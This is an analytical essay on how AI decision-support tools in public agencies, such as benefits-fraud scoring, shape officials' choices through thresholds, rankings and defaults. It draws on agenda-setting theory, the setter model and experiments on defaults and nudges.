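# The agenda-setting power of AI decision-support tools in public institutions

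## How a decision-support tool shapes a choice before the official makes it

A decision-support tool is software that informs or recommends a decision that an official formally makes. Public agencies increasingly use these tools to help staff decide which benefit claim to check, which defendant to release before trial or which homeless person to house next. Some tools only show a number for each person, while others rank a whole caseload or propose an action for the official to approve. All of them differ from full automation because an official signs off on the decision, and agencies rely heavily on that distinction. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to pick claims for review in Universal Credit, a large state benefit. The department said staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit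 Reviews* (2026).

Before a decision reaches an official, somebody has already settled which cases arrive, in what order, and with which possible actions. Political scientists call this influence agenda-setting power, and know it from committee chairs who decide what comes to a vote. The question about software is whether it changes which goals an agency pursues as well as how well it pursues them. Building a tool is the easiest way to see where that could happen.

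### Building a benefits-fraud tool

A hypothetical city benefits office receives 40,000 claims a year and cannot investigate them all. Its rules aim to keep money from people who are not entitled to it and to pay eligible people without putting them through needless trouble. For years caseworkers have used experience and hunches to choose whom to investigate, and the director wants a better method.

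The office starts by naming a problem. The same files could support "too much money goes out wrongly", "too many people are underpaid" or "too many entitled people give up halfway through the form". Picking one is a judgement about whose loss matters most, even if it reads as a plain description. Senior managers or ministers usually make that judgement, sometimes with a funder's conditions in mind. In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, a review centred on American local government, Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) note that an agency may see fraud or cost where the neighbourhood it serves sees poverty.

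Then the office needs an objective, the quantity the tool predicts, ranks by or maximises. Fraud depends on intent, which the files don't record. They do record whether an investigator stopped a payment, so the analysts have the model predict that instead. A model that predicts stopped payments will rank highest the cases that are quickest to prove, such as those with a missing payslip. One that predicts pounds recovered would tend to select large families with large awards. Researchers call translating an aim into an objective "problem formulation", and *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides it into choosing what to predict, from which inputs, and for which population.

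Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, drew on six months of fieldwork inside a corporate data science team to describe how such a choice is shaped in practice. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans, and its managers asked for "quality" leads. The business team took quality to mean that a dealer could finance the person. Dealers differed, so the team wanted to predict each dealer's decisions, but few dealers shared those decisions and it fell back on credit scores. The scores came in awkward, overlapping ranges, and the market view was that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team defined a good lead as a person above 500. This meant that people below 500 might never reach a dealer, whereas matching people to individual dealers would have given almost everyone some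 chance.

Available data and cost drove each of those steps, and Passi and Barocas report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics. The company halted the project when the model could not sort people near the cutoff. This was one firm selling sales leads, whereas a public agency must answer to a statute and a legislature. Still, Levy and colleagues describe the same substitution in government. Analysts planning fire station closures in New York measured success by response time because deaths and property damage were too rare and too subject to chance.

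In the public sector, an analyst or a vendor often chooses the objective. Levy and colleagues argue that if the agency has not decided beforehand what it wants, the model's builders make policy by choosing its target. Buying the tool can hide this further, because agencies tend to treat procurement as internal management, which is often done without the record-keeping and public justification required for a policy decision.

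The analysts train the model on past investigations, and therefore on the hunches of the caseworkers it is supposed to improve on. Amsterdam built such a tool, Smart Check, to pick welfare applications for investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its documentation. Its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas staff flagged about 7% of people in ordinary work. The city admitted that the label left room for subjective interpretation.

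Someone must also decide what counts as fair. Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.60%) than the non-Dutch (33.33%). Statistical analysis cannot show which of these gaps is unfair. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because needless investigation harms people. It handled this step well, since it gave its reasons and had the authority to decide. In a less careful project, an analyst could make the choice quickly and alone.

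### From a score to a recommendation

The model now gives each claim a probability that payment would be wrong. To turn that prediction into a recommendation, such as "Investigate this claim," somebody must first decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

Suppose an investigation costs £200 in staff time and stopping a wrongful claim saves £1,000. Suppose too that the office counts the trouble it causes an honest claimant as a loss of *h* pounds. Investigating a claim with probability *p* of being wrongful is then worthwhile when

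1,000*p* > 200 + *h*(1 − *p*), or equally *p* > (200 + *h*) / (1,000 + *h*).

If *h* is zero, the threshold is 20%. If *h* is £600, it is 50%. The model and its accuracy are the same in both cases, and only the monetary value placed on an honest person's trouble differs. Amsterdam set its threshold at a score of 0.56. Whoever is responsible for the office's aims should choose the threshold, but the choice looks technical, so it can easily be left to analysts or based on how many cases keep the investigators busy.

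A score can also make a risk seem larger than it is. Levy and colleagues cite a validation study of a pretrial tool that scored defendants' risk of missing court from 1 to 6. About 90% of those with the lowest score appeared, as did about 70% of those with the highest. A judge who sees a 6 may think the defendant is about to flee. Even a more accurate score would not settle whether a 30% chance of a missed hearing justifies jail, because that is a question about liberty.

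Next, the invented office maps scores to actions. It pays claims with scores below 20%, requests more documents for scores from 20% to 50%, and holds the payment and visits the home for scores above 50%. Setting these rules means judging what the state may do to a person on suspicion. Operations managers are the most likely to make that judgement, working from the vendor's standard menu. That menu does not include a phone call to help the claimant correct the form, because nobody thought of it.

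Finally, the designers lay out the screen, putting the riskiest claims at the top, in red, with "hold payment" already ticked. To override the tool, meaning to decide against its recommendation, an official must type a reason, while agreeing takes one click. The order, wording and effort required make up the choice architecture, and the ticked box is the default, the result that follows if the official takes the easiest route. In setting these, the designers make a value judgement about which mistake should be easier to make, though they probably think they are working on usability.

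DWP, by contrast, hides from reviewers the output of a model that scores requests for advances, the early payments available to new Universal Credit claimants. Staff who review a flagged request see no risk rating and are not told that a model sent it, and the department mixes in control cases, according to its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

### Option set, ranking and default objective

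A finished tool can affect an agency's goals in three ways. One is through the option set, the actions that the tool shows or can recommend. *The agency of algorithms*, a review of 63 publications on algorithms in government, cites a finding that a high risk score can keep a judge from considering probation. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues more broadly that authority begins before the final decision, when need is turned into a predicted cost or risk into a probability, so the options were never neutral.

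Ranking determines which cases officials review first and, when staff time is short, which ones they review at all. Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to flag suspected welfare fraud among some 30,000 recipients. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model used 315 inputs to produce a score between 0 and 1.

The third route is the default objective, the goal an official adopts by using the tool without changing it. In Santa Clara County, California, a tool predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the next year, so that they can have priority for permanent housing. The people who cost the most may well be those in greatest need, but Levy and colleagues point out that the tool could pass over young people who cost little now and may suffer more later. A housing officer who works down the list prioritizes people by cost rather than need,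 without ever being asked to choose between the two.

Automation bias, the habit of following automated advice without enough checking, strengthens all three routes. It comes partly from misplaced trust in a machine that seems scientific and partly from convenience. *The agency of algorithms* quotes a French parliamentary report as saying that a judge finds it far easier to follow a recommendation than to go through the prisoner's record, and that officials who depart from the tool have to defend themselves. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), an article on anti-fraud work in American federal agencies, treats over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable feature of deciding under pressure, separate from any flaw in the model. Agenda-setting power does not depend on automation bias, however, because even a perfectly alert official still chooses among the cases and actions the tool presents.

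### Goal drift and what resembles it

Goal drift occurs when the goals an agency's decisions serve, or the weights among them, change without an authorised person deciding to change them. Suppose caseworkers in the invented office used to investigate a claim when they thought it about as likely to be wrong as right. By the arithmetic above, they acted as if an honest claimant's trouble counted for £600. The vendor then supplies the tool with the threshold set at 20%, and nobody changes it. The office now acts as if that trouble counted for nothing, though no minister, statute or memo required this.

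Prediction error can look like drift from outside. If claims that score 50% turn out to be wrongful only 20% of the time, the office will investigate honest people it still means to spare, and more accurate scores would fix the problem. This seems to have happened in Amsterdam's 2023 pilot. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection. The pilot mostly produced more investigations, and the share ending in rejection barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for a model trained on a far more suspicious caseload than the one it scored in the pilot. The city had written down its aim, could see that the pilot was missing it, and shelved the pilot. Engineers use "shift" to describe a difference between conditions in use and those that produced the training data. Shift is a source of prediction error and resembles "drift" only in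 name.

Bias against a group is a different fault from a shift in an office's priorities. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. The department took this mismatch as a reason to retrain the model. But the unequal burden does not show whether the department has come to care more about fraud and less about prompt payment, since an office's priorities could drift badly even if it burdened every group equally.

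In instructed change, someone with authority orders new priorities and carries them out through the tool. In an October 2026 written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department restated a commitment to £14.6bn of gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by the end of 2030–31, and listed more reviews of Universal Credit claims among the means. If a model then helps staff to scrutinise doubtful claims, ministers are getting what they asked for. People may object to the policy, but ministers are responsible for it. Responsibility is less clear when a manager signs a contract in which the threshold appears only in an annex. The manager has authorised a purchase, but it is hard to say they have decided how much an honest claimant's trouble should count.

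Evidence of drift would therefore have to show that the agency's aims carried different weight in decisions even though the law, the instructions and the facts, including what officials know, were the same. DWP says its advances model is around three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random control group. Staff who receive better-chosen cases will refuse more of them even if their priorities haven't changed, so a rise in refusals is weak evidence of drift. It would be stronger evidence if the same file, with the same estimate of risk, led to a different decision because the tool offered different actions or placed the file elsewhere in the queue.

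### The case that officials still set the agenda

Agencies that run such tools can reasonably reply that officials keep the last word, and that in some places laws on human oversight require this. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department, made the decision. Frontline staff also don't always defer to a tool. *The agency of algorithms* cites Canadian correctional workers who sometimes overruled the predictions and relied on their own expertise. The direct effects can also be small. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP credited its advances model with about 7,000 refusals after staff review and savings of less than £5.0m over three years. The department paid 1.4 million advances in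 2024–25 alone.

Officials have the final say only on the cases that reach them, so the system's design matters a good deal. In Amsterdam, staff handling an application the model had not flagged could still send it for investigation. DWP hides the score from reviewers, which should guard against automation bias in individual cases, but the model has still chosen most of the cases they read.

Officials' own habits also narrow the agenda. Amsterdam's caseworkers, working without the model, wrongly investigated women more often than men. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* found that the tool was no more effective than the caseworkers during the pilot. The fair comparison is therefore between the tool's agenda and the caseworkers' old one, and neither is neutral. However, hunches vary between caseworkers and partly cancel out, while the tool applies a single threshold to every claim.

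The best argument for the tools is that a written objective is easier to inspect than a habit. Levy and colleagues grant that turning a vague policy into explicit terms can expose disagreements about what "risk" means and give critics something definite to contest. The invented office's caseworkers had no stated value of *h* for anyone to examine. But people outside the agency can inspect a written objective only if they have access to it. The public record of the DWP model gives its output, the probability that an advance is fraudulent, but omits the training data and the scale of use under freedom-of-information exemptions.

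## What theories of agenda control predict

Political scientists studied agenda-setting power for decades before public agencies began buying decision-support tools. They asked how someone without the final say could still get much of what they wanted. Their theories predict how far a list of options can shift an official's decision and what would prevent that shift.

### Settling the alternatives

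In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), a study of parties and pressure groups, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Any society has more possible conflicts than it can take up at once, and each divides people differently, so whoever chooses the conflict has much influence over who wins. A benefits office makes a similar choice when it asks which claims to investigate. People who gave up halfway through the form have no claim on file, so no ranking of claims will bring them to the office's attention.

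In the early 1960s, researchers mostly measured power by watching who won open disputes. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses disputes that are never raised. They imagined a professor who goes to a faculty meeting determined to attack a long-standing policy but says nothing, perhaps for fear of looking disloyal. The minutes would record no disagreement. Critics replied that nobody can study decisions that didn't happen. That was a fair complaint about research on city politics, but it has less force against software, because the developers of a conventional tool have to write down every action it can recommend. Anyone with access to that list can compare it with the actions the law allows, and could have noticed when US immigration enforcement stopped its detention tool from recommending release.

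John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) distinguishes the subjects that get government attention from the alternatives considered for dealing with them. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and found that presidents, their appointees and members of Congress had the most influence over which subjects got attention. Civil servants, researchers and congressional staff did most of the work of producing alternatives, largely out of public view, and dropped ideas that looked technically unworkable. People who build decision-support tools belong in this second group. A minister may put benefit fraud on the agenda, but an analyst decides whether the tool can suggest anything besides an investigation, based on what seems workable, which often means what the data can support.

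The order of a list can affect a decision even when the list leaves nothing out. Herbert Simon, who studied how administrators decide, argued in the 1940s and 1950s that people lack the time and attention to compare every option, so they look at options one after another and take the first that is good enough. He called this satisficing. Suppose an official wants to spend 50 on a programme and will accept anything within 10 of that. If a tool lists 58, 51 and 44 in that order, she takes 58. If it lists them in reverse, she takes 44. The order alone changes her decision by 14, even though both lists include 51, the option closest to her target.

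### The setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed how to calculate agenda-setting power. Their example is an American school superintendent who proposes a budget that local voters can only accept or reject. The superintendent is the "setter", the only person who can make a proposal. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback set by law, such as last year's budget or zero. The setter knows what the voters want, wants as much spending as possible, and can put only one proposal to a vote.

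The logic is easiest to follow with a single official in place of the electorate. She wants a budget of 50, and her loss from any other budget is its distance from 50. If the fallback is *r*, she accepts a proposal *x* whenever it leaves her no worse off than refusing would:

|*x* − 50| ≤ |*r* − 50|.

A fallback of 30 is 20 below the 50 she prefers, so she will accept anything from 30 to 70, and the setter proposes 70. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes.) A fallback of 45 is only 5 below, so the setter can get no more than 55. For any fallback *r* below 50, the setter gets 100 − *r*, which exceeds her preferred level by as much as the fallback falls short of it. If the fallback is 50 or more, she will refuse anything higher, and the setter proposes no change.

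The official who approves 70 makes no mistake, but the outcome is still 20 away from what she wanted. Training her to question recommendations would not change that outcome.

Romer and Rosenthal argued that if a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge, voters will approve more spending the worse the old bridge is, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. When the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one they approve. The same reasoning made Romer and Rosenthal wary of "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made agencies justify all their spending every few years. If the alternative to an agency's proposal is no budget at all, legislators who want the agency to survive may approve more than before, even though the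 reform's supporters meant it to restrain agencies.

A procedure meant as a check on a tool could make its recommendations harder to refuse by worsening the fallback, the outcome when an official refuses. If disagreeing with the tool sends a claim into a second review that takes six weeks, an official who thinks the recommendation is slightly wrong must weigh that error against six weeks of hardship for the claimant.

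### When the official can add an option

Unlike voters in a referendum, most officials can write in an option of their own. If doing so takes no effort and carries no risk, the official with the fallback of 30 adds 50 to the list and chooses it, and the setter's advantage disappears.

Usually it costs something. Suppose that finding, pricing and defending an alternative costs her the equivalent of 5 units of loss. She could still get 50, but she would be 5 units worse off for the effort, so she accepts any proposal within 5 of 50. The setter asks for 55. Writing *c* for the cost of adding an option, and keeping the fallback at or below 50, the result is

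*x* = 50 + min(50 − *r*, *c*).

This version fits advisory tools best. The setter's power depends on the fallback only until the decision-maker would rather look beyond the list than accept the fallback. After that, *c* limits the setter's power. Romer and Rosenthal thought their framework suited Californian ballot initiatives for a related reason, since people there can propose new alternatives but only at considerable expense.

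For a caseworker, *c* includes the time needed to think of another action, the knowledge needed to tell whether it is lawful, and the effort of explaining it to a supervisor. It may be close to zero for someone with twenty years' experience and the claimant's phone number, but higher for a new recruit with sixty files to clear by evening. If the recruit doesn't know that an option exists, she cannot consider adding it, and only the fallback protects her. The formula therefore predicts that the same tool will shift decisions more in an office with inexperienced, hurried staff, even if they want the same thing as staff elsewhere.

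Tools also differ from school referendums in ways that can strengthen the setter. Romer and Rosenthal assume that rejecting a proposal takes no effort. If the official has to give a written reason for saying no, and she dislikes that effort as much as an outcome 3 units further from her ideal, she will accept up to 58 instead of 55, given a fallback of 45 and no way to add options. Experiments on defaults have measured how strongly such small differences in effort affect choices. Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the setter can't control the fallback, but a software team may write the rule that an unanswered alert suspends a payment after ten days.

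Override records would show little of this. A setter who knows the official's limits never proposes anything the official would reject, so the official never overrides. If an agency's staff accept 98% of a tool's recommendations, the tool might be proposing what they want, or it might be proposing 55 every time to people who want 50.

The model does give agencies a reason to accept some loss of control. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a controlled agenda always yields a decision and keeps the cost of deciding low. An office with 40,000 claims a year could reasonably accept being 5 units off on each one in order to get through them all, provided that somebody with authority knows about the discrepancy and has agreed to it.

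### Evidence from a flying club and Oregon's schools

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) begins with a large flying club, to which Plott and Levine belonged, that was to choose its aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Members had narrowed the options to a few hundred fleets but disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda and arranged the questions to lead the club to the fleet they preferred. Such an agenda works by eliminating options. If a first vote settles how many aircraft to buy, every fleet of another size drops out, perhaps including one that most members would have preferred to the eventual winner.

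The club chose the fleet the researchers favored, but it might have done so anyway. The researchers therefore turned to laboratory committees, where they could control members' preferences by paying them according to the option chosen. In these committees, changing only the agenda could change the decision, within limits they could not yet define.

Oregon's school budgets provided a larger test of the setter model. State law let a school district raise a base amount without a vote and required voters to approve anything above it. The base was the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, so by the 1970s some districts had a usable fallback if a vote failed and others had almost none. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student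 to keep its schools open. Districts just below that line proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, although the standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%. Schools in some districts did close for several months after failed votes, so voters had reason to take the threat of closure seriously. After a first defeat, superintendents reduced their average request only from $985 to $973 per student.

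Ladha and colleagues also found that voters acted as if state aid did not exist, although it averaged $229 per student. Had voters counted it, they would have seen nearly every district as above the $211 line. The superintendents' power therefore came partly from voters' mistaken belief about what would happen after a "no" vote.

That finding may matter more for software than the main one, because a tool often supplies the official's estimate of what will happen if she does nothing. Suppose the true fallback is 45 but the tool leads her to expect 30. She will accept 70, a loss of 20, when refusing would have meant a loss of 5. In the basic model, accepting a proposal never leaves her worse off than refusing it, but with a wrong forecast it can.

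Oregon changed the fallback in 1987. After voters in several districts rejected levies and forced their schools to shut, Education Week (1989) reported, the state adopted a "safety net" that let a district keep spending at least as much as it had the previous year. The setter model predicts that superintendents should then have lost much of their leverage. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared budgets before and after the change and found that it sharply limited the use of a low fallback to win approval for large budgets. By mid-September 1987, 37 districts had resorted to the safety net, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987). This is also consistent with the model, since no increase can pass where last year's budget already gives the deciding voters as much as they want.

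Other things in Oregon may have changed in 1987, and the districts in the 1971 comparison may have differed in ways the estimates missed. But the two studies have different weaknesses and still support the same conclusion. Romer and Rosenthal worked on both, so it helps that Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, separately found that large Oregon districts relied on low fallbacks between 1981 and 1986.

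The effect is not universal. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Rosenthal (1990) conceded in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A caseworker who sees thirty recommendations a day can learn a tool's patterns and discuss them with colleagues in a way that a voter with one ballot a year cannot. The Oregon results make it plausible that a bad fallback strengthens whoever writes the options, but the 14.3% figure cannot be assumed to hold in a benefits office.

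### A setter who can propose again

The basic model allows one proposal, but software can produce a revised one in seconds. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how repeated proposals affect a setter's power. In each round of the model, the setter proposes a policy, and a majority vote decides whether it replaces the current one. The policy that survives the last round takes effect. Voters consider later rounds when they vote, and the setter cannot commit in advance to what she will propose.

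One example has four policies and three voters. The agenda setter likes W best, then X, Y and Z, and the current policy is Z.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

All three voters prefer Z to W. With three rounds, they end up with W.

The setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and each proposal passes. In the last round, the setter will propose whatever she likes best among the policies that can beat the current one, so she would replace X with W, Y with X, and Z with Y. Voters in the first round can work out that accepting Y leads eventually to W, whereas rejecting it leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. Both would rather keep Z, but neither accepting nor rejecting Y leads there. If the setter had to publish the whole sequence in advance, voters with this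 much foresight could limit her to X.

The result requires a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which means that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. If this holds and there are enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite policy, or one arbitrarily close to it where policies vary continuously. Otherwise, there are starting points from which she cannot. Manipulability almost always holds in the standard model of policies with three or more independent dimensions, and it holds when a group is dividing money. It generally fails when the group is only deciding how much of one thing to have.

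A single official with consistent preferences is fairly safe from manipulation through repeated proposals. If she wants a budget of 50 and the fallback is 30, the setter gets 70 whether he makes one proposal or a hundred, because she would reject anything higher. A grants panel is more vulnerable. Its members may disagree about which neighbourhoods, services and age groups to favour, and a manager who uses software to redraft the package after each vote could move them far from the package they started with. The manager would need a deadline and a good knowledge of their preferences. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with models in which bargaining can continue indefinitely, where the chance to reopen any decision severely limits the setter. They note that a setter with no natural deadline would gain by inventing one.

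The result applies only to tools that revise their proposals in response to objections, and mainly when a group makes the decision. Most tools now in benefits offices and courts don't do this. A fraud-scoring tool, for example, doesn't change its proposal because a caseworker rejected the last one.

### When the measure replaces the aim

In all these models, the official's wishes stay fixed. She wants 50 at the start and still wants 50 after approving 70. Sociologists have described another process, goal displacement, in which people begin to pursue the measure of an aim instead of the aim itself. Robert Merton wrote in 1940 that bureaucracies train officials to follow rules as a means to some end, and that officials then come to value the rules for their own sake. In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), Peter Blau described a version of this that he had observed in an American state employment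 office. When supervisors counted interviews, staff had reason to hurry through them and neglect clients who were hard to place. After the office began counting placements as well, some interviewers hid job openings from their colleagues.

Displacement can start with the measurable objective that a decision-support tool needs. At first, everyone in the invented benefits office knows that stopped payments are a stand-in for fraud. Then managers report the number of stopped payments as the measure of the tool's success, and team leaders use the same figure to compare staff. This gives an investigator a small reason to stop the payment in a borderline case. Her decision to stop it goes into the data for the next version of the model, which ranks similar cases higher, and a new recruit learns the job from that ranking.

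The official's own target may eventually move from 50 to 60. This shift needs a different remedy from the setter's power, and under the models, letting officials freely add any option would distinguish the two. Their decisions will return to 50 if a restricted list was the cause, but they will choose 60 without any steering if their goals have shifted. With a fallback of 30, a setter facing an official whose target is 60 could obtain 90.

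Displacement also differs from using a poor proxy. An official who still cares about wrongful claims will want a better model once she learns that stopped payments are a bad guide to them, but one who has come to care about stopped payments themselves will see nothing to fix. Appeals by the public may not expose the problem. Ji observes that work on recourse (ways to reverse an unfavourable automated decision) usually begins after someone has set the target. A claimant can show that her score is wrong and get her money while the office goes on ranking everyone by the same quantity.

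### Whose aims a list carries

Romer and Rosenthal's theory describes a strategic person. Their setter wants a bigger budget and picks 70 because it is the most she can get. A ranking model has no preferences and no budget to enlarge, so the theory may seem not to apply to it.

A limited list of options can change a decision without anyone intending it. Suppose a tool suggests a budget of 62 because similar programmes received about 62 in the past. No one involved wants this programme to have 62. The official wants 50, the fallback is 30 and she has no time to look for other options. She accepts 62 because it is only 12 away from what she wants, while the fallback is 20 away. Bachrach and Baratz allowed for unintended effects like this in 1962, when they wrote that people may raise barriers to open debate "consciously or unconsciously".

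Intent affects how proposals respond to a change in the fallback. If the fallback rises to 45, a strategic setter cuts the request to 55 and still wins approval. A tool that keeps suggesting 62 now loses, because the official would rather have 45. Better fallbacks should therefore lead to smaller requests where someone is setting the agenda deliberately, and to more overrides where nobody is. A strategic setter also pushes as far as the official will accept, while an unplanned list may miss the official's preferred amount by a little or a lot in either direction, and could easily suggest 47.

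An agenda setter can act in good faith. Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent may "quite sincerely believe" that schools need the money, and the people whose aims can shape a tool may be sincere too. A designer who has worked on fraud for ten years will probably think first of ways to catch it. A vendor comes closest to the textbook setter if its fee depends on the money recovered, because it then gains from every extra investigation. More often, a vendor sells the same menu to many agencies, and that menu fits the aims of whichever customer paid for the first version.

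The official's 50 is not always the right benchmark. If the legislature voted for 60 and caseworkers have quietly kept decisions at 50, a tool that brings decisions to 60 has reduced goal drift. If the minister ordered the move, it is instructed change, and the setter model then describes how an elected government gets its own staff to carry out its policy. So a measured gap between what officials want and what they approve is not enough to show that a tool has moved an agency away from its assigned goals. Showing that also takes evidence of what the law and the responsible minister required.

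Past data can preserve the aims of people who have left. In 1971, Oregon's school districts were still bargaining over a fallback budget that depended on what their predecessors had spent in 1916. Probably no one in 1916 meant to strengthen the superintendents of the 1970s, but the arrangement lasted until voters approved a different one. Similarly, a model trained on old investigations can reproduce caseworkers' hunches after those caseworkers have left, and the hunches stay in use until someone with authority over the tool examines them.

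## Laboratory experiments on defaults, framing and risk scores

The setter model predicts that the effort of refusing a proposal affects what an official will approve, but not by how much. Psychologists and economists have measured such effects by changing how they present a choice and counting what people pick. Most of their subjects were consumers, patients or students. A few experiments have studied officials, or asked other people to make the kind of decision officials make, and one of these tested whether seeing a risk score changes how much weight people give to risk.

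### How far a default moves a choice

In a simple default experiment, researchers give two groups the same options, preselect one option for only one group, and compare how many people in each group end up with it. Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. According to Columbia Business School, preselecting an option shifted decisions by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, a unit researchers use to compare experiments that measure different outcomes. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, a shift of that size would lead about three in four to take the preselected one.

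Results varied a lot around that average. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two of them people moved away from the default. Defaults worked better when people took them as advice from whoever had designed the choice, or as the status quo. A caseworker who finds "hold payment" already ticked could easily take it as advice, since the tool is meant to advise her. Field studies found effects about as large as laboratory studies did, according to the review *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*.

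These averages may be too high, because journals prefer positive results and researchers often don't submit the others. Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and Brosch (2022) pooled a larger set of 447 results from 212 publications on "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open, and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with statistical models that allow for unpublished studies, and estimated an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and also estimated an average of about zero.

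For software, the effect of each type of nudge matters more than the overall average. Mertens and colleagues had sorted nudges into those that change the information people see, those that assist them (with reminders, for example) and those that change the structure of the choice, such as its defaults, the effort it takes or the range of options. Maier and colleagues found evidence that the average effect of the first two types was zero. They could not tell whether structural nudges had an average effect. Their main estimate was 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if structural nudges had some average effect as if they had none. Structural changes, the kind a tool's designer makes to a screen, therefore have the best surviving evidence, but that evidence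 is compatible with anything from no effect to a fairly large one.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the corrected averages. In the pooled data, 91% of the estimates are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost as many nudges backfire as work, so the models have to treat the missing negative estimates as unpublished. But it may be that few nudges backfire, most do very little, and a minority do a lot. The published results alone cannot show which is right. Under the same models that put the overall average near zero, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

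Other critics reject the averages themselves. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, argued that pooled estimates of nudging combine invalid tests with results that can't sensibly be compared, and they made the same complaint about the 0.43 average on their blog, Data Colada. In one of the pooled studies, for example, researchers served larger portions in a cafeteria on some days, and customers ate more. The study entered the collection with an effect of 3.08 standard deviations, mainly because everyone who finished the main course got the same maximum value, which made the standard deviation small. Replication Index calculates that the effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80 standard deviations. It is also hard to see how a finding about portion sizes applies to a pre-ticked box in a benefits office.

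Both sides agree that effects vary widely. Maier and colleagues found evidence of variation in every type of nudge, and wrote that some nudges might work even where the average effect is zero. An agency therefore cannot assume from a low average that its own default has little effect. To find out, it has to switch the default off for some of its staff and compare the results.

### Smaller effects in government trials

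Government trials avoid much of the publication problem because the units that run them keep records of the failures too. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test such changes in public programmes. Across the 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, a nudge raised take-up of the intended behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

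An effect of 1.4 percentage points would still matter to an agency that makes the same decision thousands of times. If a preticked box changed caseworkers' decisions on 1.4% of the invented benefits office's 40,000 claims a year, it would change 560 decisions, all toward the option the designer had ticked.

In *Scaling Nudges*, Bø, Eika and colleagues (2025) analysed 123 trials from the nudge literature and two large trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. They found smaller effects when researchers measured outcomes broadly, because a broad measure picks up people who do more of one thing and less of another. Effects were also smaller among people with little motivation to do what the nudge encouraged. A caseworker with time for ten home visits a week may likewise respond to a ticked box by visiting one claimant instead of another. An evaluation that looked only at the ticked cases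 would record an extra visit, although the total had stayed the same. The office's priorities might still have changed, but detecting this would require comparing who got visits before and after.

### Officials and the wording of advice

Experiments offer little evidence that officials' training, rules and supervisors make them less sensitive to presentation than shoppers are. In *Cognitive Biases in Performance Appraisal*, Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli (2017) found that public managers and employees rated a worker's performance closer to a number they had been shown beforehand, an effect known as anchoring. A risk score at the top of a file could have the same effect.

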